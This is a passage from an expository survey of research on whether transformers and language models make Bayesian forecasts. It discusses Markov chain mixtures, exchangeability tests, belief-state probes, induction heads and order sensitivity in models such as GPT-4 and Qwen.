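All of these sources except the coins are mixtures of Markov chains, and they differ in what one row of the transition table reveals about the others. In the pair sources, every token stands for a pair whose two parts follow independent Markov chains, so a predictor that decodes the tokens can learn two small tables instead of one with 64 rows. In the shared-base source, every row is a distorted copy of one distribution over tokens, so a token that is common after one symbol tends to be common after others. A setting called *depth* controls the distortion, and at depth zero all rows are the same.

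The coin experiment tests whether a network learns a prior from its training data. Feder and Urbanke trained one two-layer transformer on coins with bias 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with a bias drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then gave both networks the same sequences from 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the first network was 2.293 bits lower than that of the second. For exact Bayesian predictors with the same two priors, the difference is 2.290 bits. The standard error of each figure is 0.015. Neither network was given a prior explicitly, so the close match suggests that each learned one from its training data.

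The hidden code is much harder. There are 259,459,200 essentially different codes for 16 tokens, and the code changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer which tokens share a part from the sequence itself. After 1,024 tokens, informed Bayes has a regret of 0.038 bits, and a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pair structure has a regret of 0.124. Two-layer transformers did no better than the predictor that ignores the pairs, with regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 in two training runs. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040 in both runs.

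On the shared-base source, eight-layer transformers had a loss at most 0.007 bits per token above that of informed Bayes at every length tested, up to 1,024 tokens. With the code known, two-layer transformers came close, though one gap was 0.124 bits after 32 tokens. Four-layer transformers cut the largest gap to less than 0.05 bits. The larger networks for the hidden code and the shared base also had more training and a different learning-rate schedule, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training.

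On the pooled source, a predictor that doesn't know the family loses at most $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits over the whole sequence, however long it is, compared with one that does. But it may never be able to identify the family. The shared-base and uniform-base families can both produce any transition table without zeros, and Feder and Urbanke prove that, for 16/27 of the prior probability, both remain possible after unlimited data. Knowing the exact table is enough to forecast as well as possible, whichever family it came from. In the Diaconis–Freedman theorem, the latent is the table. The family is an extra label that the law doesn't always determine.

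### Four tests with the weights fixed

Training is supposed to produce close agreement on familiar sequences, so Feder and Urbanke worked out how informed Bayes responds in four other situations and then measured the transformers there without more training. All figures below are in bits per token.

| Test | Informed Bayes | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelled source: regret after 1,024 tokens | 2.299 | 2.309 |
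| Two new transition tables: regret after 1,024 tokens | 0.417 | 0.416 |
| First visit to a token: saving over a uniform forecast, after 64 tokens | 0.799 | 0.793 |
| Token order: saving from using it, after 64 tokens | 0.262 | 0.263 |

For the relabelled source, they took a network trained on pairs with a known code and scrambled the labels of the 64 tokens. The new source is just as predictable as the old one, but its structure no longer fits the code. Informed Bayes has a prior that allows only two independent chains, which excludes the new source, so part of its regret remains however long the context is. They calculated from the test sources alone that this regret tends to 2.237 bits as the sequence gets longer. After 1,024 tokens, the transformer's regret was 2.309 bits. Informed Bayes had a regret of 2.299 bits on the same sequences, which is a fairer comparison at that length than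 the limit.

The saving on a first visit shows whether evidence passes between rows. When a token appears for the first time, no transitions from it have been observed, so a predictor with independent, uniform rows gives every next token equal probability. In the shared-base source, the other rows provide a good deal of information about the new one, and the transformer used nearly all of it. In the uniform-base source, the other rows provide no information about which tokens are likely, and the transformer trained on that source saved less than 0.0005 bits, as expected.

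To measure the value of token order, they trained a second transformer on sequences in which they had shuffled every token after the first. Shuffled tokens are exchangeable, so this network could learn frequencies but not transitions. Both networks then predicted the same unshuffled sequences. At depth zero, where order carries no information, the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse. At depth three, after 64 tokens, it needed 0.263 fewer bits per token than the network trained on shuffled sequences. The corresponding gap between informed Bayes and a Bayesian predictor that uses only frequencies was 0.262 bits.

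### A changing source and a fixed latent

The remaining test bears most directly on the difference between fixed and changing latents. Training used pair sources whose tables never change within a sequence. In the test, one or both tables switched to new ones after 256 tokens, and neither predictor received any signal. These are the regrets after 1,024 tokens, at depth four:

| | Informed Bayes | Transformer |
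|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.062 | 0.066 |
| One new table | 0.236 | 0.239 |
| Two new tables | 0.417 | 0.416 |

Informed Bayes treats all 1,024 tokens as evidence about one fixed pair of tables. Suppose a table entry changes from 0.1 to 0.5 a quarter of the way through the sequence, and the sequence visits that row at the same rate before and after the change. A predictor that pools all the evidence then forecasts about 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.4. A predictor that allowed for changes could discard the old evidence and get close to 0.5.

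The transformer behaved like the predictor that pools. If it had started afresh at the change, its regret after 768 tokens from the new tables would have been about 0.1 bits, because the same network reached that level after 725 tokens of an unchanged source. Its actual regret was 0.416 bits, against 0.417 for informed Bayes. So a network trained only on fixed sources responded to a changing one as an exact Bayesian with a fixed latent does.

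Feder and Urbanke also report that the network's extra regret is 0.173 bits with one new table and 0.350 bits with two, close to the expected 0.345. That expected figure is twice the network's own extra regret with one new table and does not come from informed Bayes. They note that any predictor that handles the two parts separately and symmetrically shows the same doubling. The doubling is therefore evidence that the network keeps the two parts apart, while the evidence for the fixed latent is the match between 0.416 and 0.417.

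The agreement was less complete in a control with coins, where the bias was 0.2 for 128 tosses and 0.8 from then on. The first 128 tosses contain about 77 more 0s than 1s, so exact Bayes with the two-coin prior gives odds of about $4^{77}$ to one against the 0.8 coin. It needs roughly another 128 tosses to cancel these odds, and for most of that time its regret is about 1.2 bits per toss. The transformer trained on two coins also adapted late, but about 100 tosses after the change its regret was 0.174 bits lower than that of exact Bayes. The transformer trained on uniformly drawn biases stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian reference.

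A sequence that switches like this has negligible probability under the two-coin law, so the training loss hardly constrains the network's predictions on it. A claim that a network's law has a fixed latent is therefore well supported only for sequences like those in training. Agreement outside that range, as with the new tables, is an additional finding about how the network generalises. These networks had at most 26 million parameters and 64 symbols, far fewer of each than a typical language model has.

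### Stored chains and counted transitions

Feder and Urbanke drew a new source for every training sequence, so their networks could not memorise the sources. Ezra Edelman and colleagues did the same in 2024 with Markov chains whose rows were drawn independently and uniformly. The best predictor for that family adds one to each transition count. During training, their transformers first made uniform forecasts, then used symbol frequencies, and finally used transition counts. The last stage depended on *statistical induction heads*, attention heads that look up earlier visits to the current symbol and average what followed, in effect reading one row of the successor array.

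The outcome changes when the number of training chains is limited. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, drew a fixed set of transition tables over ten symbols and trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated from them. Given a new sequence, a network can identify which stored chain generated it and use that chain's table, or it can ignore the stored chains and estimate a table from the sequence's transition counts. Identification needs fewer tokens and lets evidence about one row inform predictions for another, as in the example of the drawer with two tables. However, it fails on chains outside the stored set.

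Gibson and colleagues compared the networks with four Bayesian predictors, which either identify a stored chain or estimate a new one, and use either symbol frequencies or transition counts to do so. Nearly every network started with frequencies. What it did next depended on the number of chains:

- With few chains, it came to identify stored chains, at first from frequencies and later from transitions.
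- With an intermediate number, it suddenly began to estimate tables from transition counts, and so could predict new chains, but with more training it went over to identifying stored ones.
- With many chains, it began to estimate tables in the same sudden way and kept doing so.

They attribute the boundary between few and intermediate numbers of chains to a race between two circuits. They suggest that the boundary between intermediate and many is set by a limit on how many chains the network can encode and retrieve. As the number of chains approaches this limit, the period in which the network can predict new chains grows roughly as the inverse square of the distance to the limit.

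The prior over transition tables implied by the network's forecasts changes during training. At one point it spreads over all tables, and later it concentrates on those in the training set. The training distribution remains the same finite mixture of chains. The best predictor for this mixture identifies which chain generated the sequence, so a network that estimates tables from counts is not yet optimal for its training data. The latents that describe a network can therefore depend on when training stops.

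*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) calculates when such a shift should happen in a simpler model. There are $D$ topics, each a randomly drawn distribution over $V$ tokens. Every document picks one topic and draws all its tokens from it, so the tokens are exchangeable. One predictor stores the $D$ topics and infers which one generated the document. The other predicts each token in proportion to its count so far plus one, which is optimal for a new topic. With enough context, both do equally well on a document from one of the $D$ topics, but the first needs a number of tokens that grows like $\log D$ and the second needs about $V$.

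A learner has to estimate the $D$ topics before it can use them. Cagnetta and Christensen show that, after $M$ training tokens, the best possible learner still loses about

$$\frac{D(V-1)}{2M}$$

per token more than a predictor that knows the topics. The loss here is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. With 512 topics over 32 tokens there are 15,872 numbers to estimate, and a corpus ten times that size leaves an excess of 0.05 nats. The counting rule is one simple map from counts to forecasts, with about $V^2$ parameters if a network has to learn it, and the number of topics doesn't matter. With many topics, the counting rule therefore becomes available long before the topics do.

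They trained one-layer transformers with different numbers of topics, tokens and documents. The losses on familiar topics lay on a single curve when plotted against training tokens per topic parameter, and this curve declined at the predicted rate. As the corpus grew, the loss on new topics fell and then rose. A network trained on enough data therefore loses its ability to handle new topics, unless something like limited size or early stopping prevents this. They object to calling the later stage memorisation, because the network has stored topics rather than documents.

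De Finetti's theorem applies to both predictors, and in both the latent is a distribution over tokens that stays fixed for the document. They differ only in the mixing measure, which is uniform over all distributions for the counting rule and puts equal weight on $D$ points for the other predictor. Whether a network's law contains a definite list of topics thus depends on the size of its training corpus, even when the source has such a list.

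### Loss curves for several ergodic components

Riechers and colleagues show that when the training data have several ergodic components, a perfectly trained predictor's forecast within a single text is the posterior predictive, to which every component contributes. The predictor's performance on one kind of text therefore depends on every other kind in its training data.

Evidence can make forecasts worse for a while. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have bias 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and is in fact fair. Before the first toss, the forecast probability of heads is 0.5 and the expected loss is 1 bit. After a head, the posterior shifts towards the 3/4 coin, the forecast rises to 0.583, and the expected loss rises to 1.020 bits. After two tosses, the expected loss averages 1.031 bits. It falls back towards 1 only after enough tosses to rule out the biased coins. Averaged over all three coins, the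 loss falls from the start. Riechers and colleagues found the same rise and fall in transformers trained on such coins and tested on a fair one.

With a few coins, the excess loss eventually shrinks exponentially. As the number of evenly spaced coins grows, the excess loss after $n$ tokens approaches $1/(2n)$ nats, so each doubling of the context halves it. Language models show a similar power-law decline, which could come from a static latent or from nested grammars. Riechers and colleagues point out that nested grammars can produce power laws even in a source with a single ergodic component. Natural language has both static latents and nested grammars, so the shape of the loss curve can't distinguish their effects.

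Their derivation uses only the training law and the assumption that training has minimised the loss, so it applies to any architecture. They check this with the source that mentions either Mr. Dursley or Mr. Wonka. As a transformer learns to repeat the name that has already appeared, its training loss drops abruptly, which other researchers had linked to induction heads. A recurrent network showed the same drop, although it has no attention heads.

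### Belief states inside networks

The most direct evidence on internals comes from work on belief states. In a model with three hidden states, the belief state is three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each token moves the point according to the update formula from the first section, and the points for all possible pasts form a pattern that depends on the source. Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in transformers trained on tokens from HMMs, a linear map from the *residual stream* (the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer at each token) recovers the belief state and therefore the pattern in the triangle. Keenan Pepper reported the same kind of geometry in recurrent networks in 2024, and in 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues described how constraints on belief updates shape it in transformers.

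When a source has both a fixed and a changing latent, each entry of the belief state is the probability of a value of the fixed latent times the probability of a value of the changing latent given that fixed value. Suppose the tokens so far make a recipe 80% likely and a court judgment 20% likely, and a recipe would be at the ingredients with probability 0.7 and at the method with probability 0.3. The entries for the recipe are then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the remaining 0.2 is spread over the stages of a judgment. As the evidence for a recipe grows, the judgment's entries shrink towards zero, but the recipe's entries keep changing with every stage. Cagnetta and Christensen describe work from 2026 by Kyle Ray, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai on the geometry of such mixtures, which becomes sparser as the context gets longer.

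How much a linear map of this kind shows depends on the source. For the drawer of two coins, the forecast for a 1 is $0.2+0.6w$, where $w$ is the probability that the 0.8 coin was drawn. Any network with the right forecast therefore already encodes $w$ in its output, so a map that recovers $w$ shows very little. A linear map is more informative when the belief state contains information that the next forecast doesn't, as in the repeating pattern 0, 1, random bit. A transformer can reread all earlier tokens at every step, so it doesn't have to represent its position in the pattern before it needs it. If a linear map can still recover the position from the network's activations, the next forecast doesn't explain why it is there.

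The belief state also depends on which HMM the researcher picks. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin with alternating hands, starting with the left. An HMM of this process can include the hand in its hidden state, and the position in the sequence determines the hand. Transformers receive the position with every token, so a linear map could well recover the hand from the network's activations, although the hand doesn't affect any forecast.

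### Probing for topics

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a quantity from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues used linear probes to look for topic proportions, arguing from de Finetti's theorem that a good predictor of exchangeable words must infer these proportions. They generated 10,000 documents of 100 words from an LDA model with five topics and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, so that the theorem applied exactly, and trained a small autoregressive transformer on them from scratch. They then trained a probe to predict each document's true topic proportions from the network's final layer, using either the last token's representation or the average over all tokens, whichever worked better.

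They ran the same test on a small BERT, a network that fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and on two yardsticks. One was LDA itself. The other was a table of word vectors trained together with the probe for this purpose alone. The figures give the percentage of documents for which the method picked the right main topic, where guessing would get about 20%:

| Evenness of the topic blends | Autoregressive transformer | BERT | LDA | Word vectors |
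|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| 0.8 | 75.5 | 51.5 | 82.6 | 80.9 |
| 1.0 | 70.5 | 46.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |

Higher values in the first column mean that documents mix their topics more evenly and the task is harder. The transformer came within ten points of LDA throughout, which shows that its representation contains much of the information about topics.

The last column shows why presence alone is weak evidence. A table of word vectors, with no language model, did better than the transformer at every setting. Topic proportions are easy to estimate from the words in a document, so a probe might also succeed on a network that merely passed on its input words. As a control, Zhang and colleagues made five data sets from five different topic models, trained a transformer on each, and probed every transformer on every data set. The probes did well only when the transformer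 had trained on the data set in question. If they had relied only on the identity of the words, they would have done well in every case. The pattern was weaker for BERT.

The BERT results also weaken the link with de Finetti's theorem, which applies to probability distributions over sequences. A masked model doesn't define such a distribution, because its separate predictions need not be consistent with one another, yet at the easiest setting BERT did as well as the transformer. Evidently a model can represent topics without defining a distribution over sequences.

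Zhang and colleagues also probed GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT on newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles, and again found topic information. Natural text has no true topic proportions to compare against, so the probe's target was LDA's own estimate. A successful probe therefore shows that the network's representation contains what LDA extracts from the word counts, but not that the documents have these topics, because LDA's topics are not unique.

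### From predictions to internals

The step from good forecasts to an internal latent has five parts, which often go by in a single sentence:

1. On sequences like those in training, the network's forecasts match those of the Bayesian predictor.
2. The Bayesian forecasts depend on the past only through certain statistics, such as transition counts.
3. So the network's forecasts are a function of those statistics.
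4. So the network contains a quantity that stands for the belief state over the latent.
5. The network's forecasts come from that quantity.

The match between the network's forecasts and the optimal ones is measured, and Feder and Urbanke show how precise it can be. The sufficient statistics are derived mathematically. Together, these imply that the network's output must be nearly the same after any two pasts with the same sufficient statistics, as long as both are common enough in training to affect the loss. The network need not represent those statistics internally for this to hold.

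Near-Bayesian predictions do not show that a transformer has a quantity that represents the belief state. For the hidden code, informed Bayes averages over 259 million codes, and the eight-layer transformers came within about 0.002 bits of it after 1,024 tokens. As Feder and Urbanke note, no network can go through all those codes, so these transformers must reach nearly the same forecasts in some other way. They hypothesize that the layers compare the successors of different tokens and group tokens that behave alike. They also say that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

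D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, show in detail how a small circuit can match a Bayesian forecast without anything that looks like a belief state. Their networks predict Markov chains whose rows have independent Dirichlet priors, so the best forecast is a count plus a constant. An induction head gives every earlier visit to the current symbol a weight $e^\beta$, and a special marker at the start of the sequence a weight $e^\kappa$, which it spreads evenly over the $V$ symbols. If $\beta$ is large, so that other positions hardly count, the forecast for symbol $m$ after $N$ visits, $N(m)$ of them followed by $m$, is

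$$\frac{c+N(m)}{cV+N},\qquad c=\frac{e^{\kappa-\beta}}{V}.$$

With two symbols and $c=1$, this is the counting rule for a uniform prior. The ratio between two attention weights encodes the prior. At each position, the circuit computes the row it needs from the text, without needing a transition table or a distribution over tables. Trained transformers with the start marker matched the Bayesian predictor for this prior. Without the marker, they smoothed their estimates by also counting partial matches of the context.

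*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) studies sequences in which each token depends on one of the last few tokens. The latent is a set of weights, fixed for each sequence, that determine how often each of those positions is used. This latent is easier to find, but the network has an estimate of it rather than a belief state. The transition table is the same for all sequences, so a network can store it. Suppose a two-symbol table repeats a symbol with probability 0.9, the last two tokens are 1 and then 0, and the next token is 1. If both positions were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the next token depended on the earlier one is 0.9. A three-layer transformer can add up these probabilities for each position over the sequence and turn the sums into a single set of weights with one step of mirror descent, an optimisation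 method.

D'Angelo and Flammarion prove that this construction approximates the Bayesian forecast to first order. They also trained transformers from scratch, and the resulting forecasts and attention patterns were close to those of the construction. The network therefore contains a best guess at the weights without recording how uncertain that guess is, whereas the belief state is a distribution over possible weights. When the guess is good, the two are hard to tell apart from their forecasts alone.

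The last step, showing how a quantity inside the network affects its forecasts, requires an intervention. Gibson and colleagues took a step toward this by replacing the signal along each connection between parts of the network with its average over many sequences and measuring how far the forecasts moved. Networks that identified stored chains had a circuit that condenses the sequence into a representation of the chain, which later layers combine with the current symbol. Networks that estimated new transition tables had an induction head instead. In this case, the first group has something that deserves to be called a stored latent, while the second looks up transitions as needed. But a minimal version of the condensing circuit could also estimate new tables in some configurations, so even the best possible forecasts for new chains are not enough to determine which mechanism a network uses.

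The drawer of two coins allows a sharper test. After 1, 1, the probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.94 and the forecast for another 1 is 0.76. Suppose a probe finds a direction in the network's activations that tracks this probability. If the network forecasts by updating this quantity, setting it to 0.5 should lower the forecast to 0.5, and after one more 1 the forecast should be 0.68, as if the sequence had just begun. If the forecast doesn't move, the network doesn't use the quantity to make it. If the forecast moves to 0.5 but returns to 0.79 after the next 1, as it would have without the intervention, the network used the quantity for only one prediction and then recomputed its forecast from the tokens.

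## Tests of exchangeability on pretrained language models

Pretrained language models learn from text in which order nearly always matters, and nobody specifies a prior over coin biases for them. De Finetti's theorem applies to such a model only if its distribution over sequences is exchangeable, at least after a prompt that introduces data whose order carries no information. Falck and colleagues give a practical reason to check this. Halfway through a drug trial with 100 patients, a company could ask a language model to generate the outcomes of the remaining 50 and use the completed data to decide whether to stop early. The patients have no natural order, so if the predictions depend on which missing patient the model generates first, the decision is partly arbitrary.

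### Coins, measurements and patients

Falck and colleagues ran an early systematic test in 2024. Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws from one source, or records of independent patients, and then listed some observations. They used three kinds of data:

- tosses of a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7;
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean of −1, 0 or 1;
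- records of patients, half of whom have a fever, where a patient has the disease with probability 0.7 given a fever and 0.3 otherwise.

The model then continued the list. For coins and numbers, the prompt contained 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the continuation was half or twice as long. Falck and colleagues generated 200 continuations for each setting. For the patients, the prompt contained 80 or 100 records (the main text and the appendix give different numbers), and the continuation was half as long.

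The tests covered the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest of these models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for 2026 models.

Falck and colleagues tested two consequences of the martingale property, which every exchangeable predictor has. The first statistic compares the two halves of a continuation. If $z_i^{(j)}$ is the $i$-th generated value in continuation $j$, there are $J$ continuations of length $m$, and $g$ is a function such as the value itself or its square, then

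$$T_1=\frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(g(z_i^{(j)})-g(z_{i+m/2}^{(j)})\Big).$$

For coin tosses, the first statistic is the share of 1s in the first half of the generated tosses minus the share in the second half, and its expected value is zero under the martingale property. The second statistic multiplies each generated value by the difference between the value one step later and the value $k$ steps later, then averages the products. For coin tosses, it measures how much more often two neighbouring tosses are both 1 than two tosses $k$ steps apart.

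The lamp whose reports are right with probability 0.8 shows why both statistics are needed. Before any reports, each future report is 1 with probability one half, so the first statistic is zero on average. But two neighbouring reports are both 1 with probability 0.32, while two reports five steps apart are both 1 with probability only 0.28, so the second statistic is positive.

Both statistics fluctuate by chance. To measure how much, Falck and colleagues generated 300 batches of continuations from a reference Bayesian predictor, with a uniform prior for the coins, and took the range that contained 95% of the results. The choice of prior made little difference; for one coin setting, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours 0s moved the range by about 0.0001.

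They also reshuffled the observed data before every continuation. The statistics therefore average over the orders of the prompt and do not show whether order changes the forecasts, so the coin experiment tests only the martingale property. For sequences of 0s and 1s, exchangeability is equivalent to the martingale property together with forecasts that do not depend on the order of the past. Order-free forecasts alone do not guarantee that 01 and 10 are equally likely after any past, but the martingale property does. It makes the probability that the next symbol is 1, which is P(10) + P(11), equal to the probability that the symbol after it is 1, which is P(01) + P(11), so P(10) = P(01).

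### Short and long continuations

With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the Bayesian range on both statistics. GPT-4 was the main exception, for the coins with bias 0.3 and 0.5. With 100 generated tosses, models fell outside the range more often. When Falck and colleagues gave 100 tosses to Llama 2 and Mistral and generated 1,000 more, the share of 1s kept rising over the continuation.

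The short test is also less sensitive. With 200 continuations of a fair coin, chance alone moves the first statistic by up to about ±0.03 with 25 tosses per continuation, but only about ±0.014 with 100. A small, constant difference between the two halves could therefore go undetected in the short test but be detected in the long one.

Errors can also accumulate. If a model departs from Bayesian forecasting with probability 0.01 at each toss, the probability of at least one departure is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues considered some departures inevitable, so they focused on short continuations and removed outliers before calculating the statistics.

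The models did worse on normally distributed numbers, which take several tokens each. With a mean of −1, 100 observations and 50 generated numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 fell outside the Bayesian range. But GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of about 0.71, although the prompt gave the variance as 1. For a Bayesian predictor that takes the variance as 1, uncertainty about the mean can only add to the variance of the generated numbers, so no prior over the mean can explain 0.71. With a mean of 0, the models often passed the tests on short continuations. On the patient records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell outside the range.

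A third statistic measures uncertainty. Each continuation gives an estimate of the coin's bias, and the spread of these estimates approximates the width of the martingale posterior. For a Bayesian predictor, the width shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of observations. The width shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5's estimates were too close together after few observations and too spread out after many. A prior concentrated near the true bias could explain the narrow spread at the start, but it would also keep the spread narrow later. The larger GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

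GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may make forecasts less Bayesian, but two models are not enough to separate its effect from other differences. After they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 coin sequences with randomly drawn biases, it met the conditions more often, but not always.

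### How much the order of examples costs

Averaging can remove a forecast's dependence on the order of the examples in a prompt. Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, shuffle the examples several times and average the model's forecasts. Their method also requires that adding made-up questions and model-generated answers to the prompt leaves the forecast unchanged on average. They enforce this by using only questions for which the change is small, so their method gives no evidence that the model meets the condition in general.

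Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable, and ask how much this costs in prediction. Their measure is the gap from the previous section, in bits per symbol. Let $b$ be the Bayesian forecast, $q^g$ the model's forecast when the examples appear in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of $q^g$ over all orders. Write $\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q)$ for the expected extra loss of $q$ when $b$ is right. Then

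$$\mathbb E_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g)=\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,$$

where $J\ge0$ is the cost of using a single order instead of the average. Suppose the Bayesian probability of a 1 is 0.7, and the model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for the other. The average is exactly right, so the first term is zero. A single order costs 0.031 or 0.041 bits, so $J$ is 0.036 bits. A large change in the forecast therefore costs little.

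Chlon and colleagues measured the gap for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, after 256 examples:

| Data | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| two symbols | 0.020 bits | 0.011 bits |
| four symbols | 0.039 bits | 0.022 bits |

These figures are for adjusted forecasts. Chlon and colleagues used only the probabilities of the permitted symbols, which added up to more than 0.999, and mixed in 1% of a uniform forecast to limit the penalty for probabilities near zero.

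After 256 tosses, an exact Bayesian predictor loses only about 0.003 bits per toss compared with a predictor that knows the coin's bias. The smaller Qwen model loses a further 0.020 bits, so its forecasts are about as good as those of an exact Bayesian predictor after some 30 tosses. For the larger model, the equivalent is about 50 tosses. Both models predict the coin well, but they use much less information than the 256 tosses contain.

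Forecasts can also depend on order even when the gap is small. Chlon and colleagues prove a bound on how much forecasts for different orders can differ, given the average gap. For a gap of 0.020 bits, the typical difference between forecasts for two random orders can be as large as 17 percentage points.

On a harder task, the smaller Qwen model saw pairs of numbers from a noisy linear relationship and predicted the next digit. The gap between its forecasts and the Bayesian ones fell from 0.388 bits after 25 pairs to 0.131 after 100. With two input numbers instead of one, it fell from 0.669 to 0.318. Both gaps were still much larger than for coins.

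Chlon and colleagues also compared the models with a predictor that uses each symbol's observed frequency as its probability. The models' forecasts were closer to the Bayesian ones, especially after few examples, and the difference disappeared as examples accumulated. But after few examples the frequency predictor gives probability zero to every symbol that has not yet appeared, so almost any sensible forecast is closer to the Bayesian one. Another predictor that they class as non-Bayesian adds one to each count, which for independent draws is exactly the posterior predictive under a uniform prior. The comparison with observed frequencies shows that the models do not simply copy frequencies, but it is weak evidence of Bayesian inference.

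### Repeated answers to one question

Coin tosses are an unusual task for a language model. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead test the martingale property on multiple-choice questions. They prompt the model to assign a probability to each option and then write a list of 100 answers, each drawn independently from those probabilities. After each answer, they read the probabilities for the next one directly from the model instead of estimating them from samples.

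On a question from CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, the average forecast of Llama 3.1 8B shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then settled. To reduce the drift, Kim and colleagues started the list with a few *seed answers*, obtained by asking the model the plain question several times. They also fine-tuned the model with a loss that pulls its early forecasts towards its forecasts a few answers later. Each method reduced the drift for Llama and for OLMo 3 7B, and combining them worked best. Seed answers also reduced it in a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

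For Llama, each cell gives the percentage of correct answers and then the calibration error (the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy).

| Method | CommonsenseQA | ARC-Challenge | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| list without seed answers | 50.0 / 0.13 | 62.6 / 0.16 | 46.0 / 0.18 |
| list with five seed answers | 78.0 / 0.20 | 80.7 / 0.13 | 61.2 / 0.13 |
| fine-tuned, five seed answers | 77.0 / 0.07 | 80.5 / 0.08 | 62.2 / 0.16 |
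| one plain question | 78.0 / 0.11 | 80.5 / 0.13 | 61.2 / 0.25 |

Calibration did not improve steadily as drift fell. On CommonsenseQA, Llama's calibration was worse with five seed answers than with none. OLMo's calibration error on TinyMMLU was 0.09 for the list without seeds and 0.30 after fine-tuning with five seeds. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property makes forecasts consistent with one another but doesn't guarantee that they match the facts.

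Kim and colleagues interpret the settled distribution as the model's true belief, which the model reaches after a few answers. The accuracy figures don't support this. Without seeds, the long-run answers were right for half of the CommonsenseQA questions, while asking each question once in plain form gave 78%. They argue from the law of total expectation that seed answers leave the average long-run distribution unchanged. That would follow if the seeds came from the same prompt as the list, but they come from the plain question, and the jump from 50% to 78% suggests that the seeds change the result considerably.

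A stable average also does not guarantee the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues point out and the lamp example shows. Their main drift measure therefore compares forecasts made after particular beginnings of the list.

The two experiments are consistent, although drift grew with length for the coins and faded for the questions. The coin's bias is unknown, so each toss should change the forecast. A model that followed Kim and colleagues' instructions exactly would ignore its earlier answers and give the same forecast on every line. Its distribution over lists would be exchangeable, but the mixing measure would put all its weight on one distribution.

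### What a failed test rules out

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their results rule out the more specific claim that a model's forecasts for a list are the posterior predictive of independent draws from an unknown source, under some prior. If the forecasts lack the martingale property, the model's distribution over the list is not exchangeable, as it would have to be under any such prior.

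They also describe such a model as following no reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning, which goes too far. Any predictor's next-token probabilities are the conditional probabilities of the distribution it defines over sequences, and even a perfect predictor of a known Markov chain lacks the martingale property. In the trial example, the model's forecast for a patient can change on average when it generates other patients first, because the patient then appears later in the text. This change violates exchangeability but is consistent with the rules of probability.

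A predictor that fails the test of exchangeability may still be a Bayesian mixture with other components. Suppose a predictor's prior gives probability 0.9 to the drawer with the 0.2 coin and the 0.8 coin, and 0.1 to the lamp. It gives 110 probability 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.096 = 0.0816 and 101 probability 0.0802, so it fails the test although it is Bayesian by construction. A language model could fail for a similar reason, because its training text may contain "random" tosses that people made up, and people often avoid long runs. A good predictor of such text should not treat every list as exchangeable, even if the prompt describes the tosses as independent. A steady rise in the share of 1s over 1,000 tosses is harder to explain this way, since nothing in the observed data suggests that later tosses differ from earlier ones. Xie and colleagues' model of documents isn't exchangeable either,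 and Falck and colleagues note that it falls outside their hypothesis for this reason.

The tests also cover only text that follows a particular kind of prompt, so a model can fail on coin tosses and still have a static latent for a document's language or subject. Llama 2's predictions drifted on coin tosses, but Zhang and colleagues found topic information in its activations.

An approximately Bayesian model can fail an exact test of exchangeability. Chlon and colleagues measured how far two Qwen models were from one Bayesian reference on simple data, but a model that is close to the reference on such data may still be far from it elsewhere.

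Passing the tests does not prove that a model is exchangeable. The urn that gains one ball after the first draw and two after the second has the martingale property, so both of Falck and colleagues' statistics are zero on average, but its draws are not exchangeable.

### Testing Markov exchangeability

None of these experiments tests Markov exchangeability or includes a model released in 2026. The natural next step would be to test models on data from a Markov chain with an unknown transition table, since a language model has to use the order of symbols.

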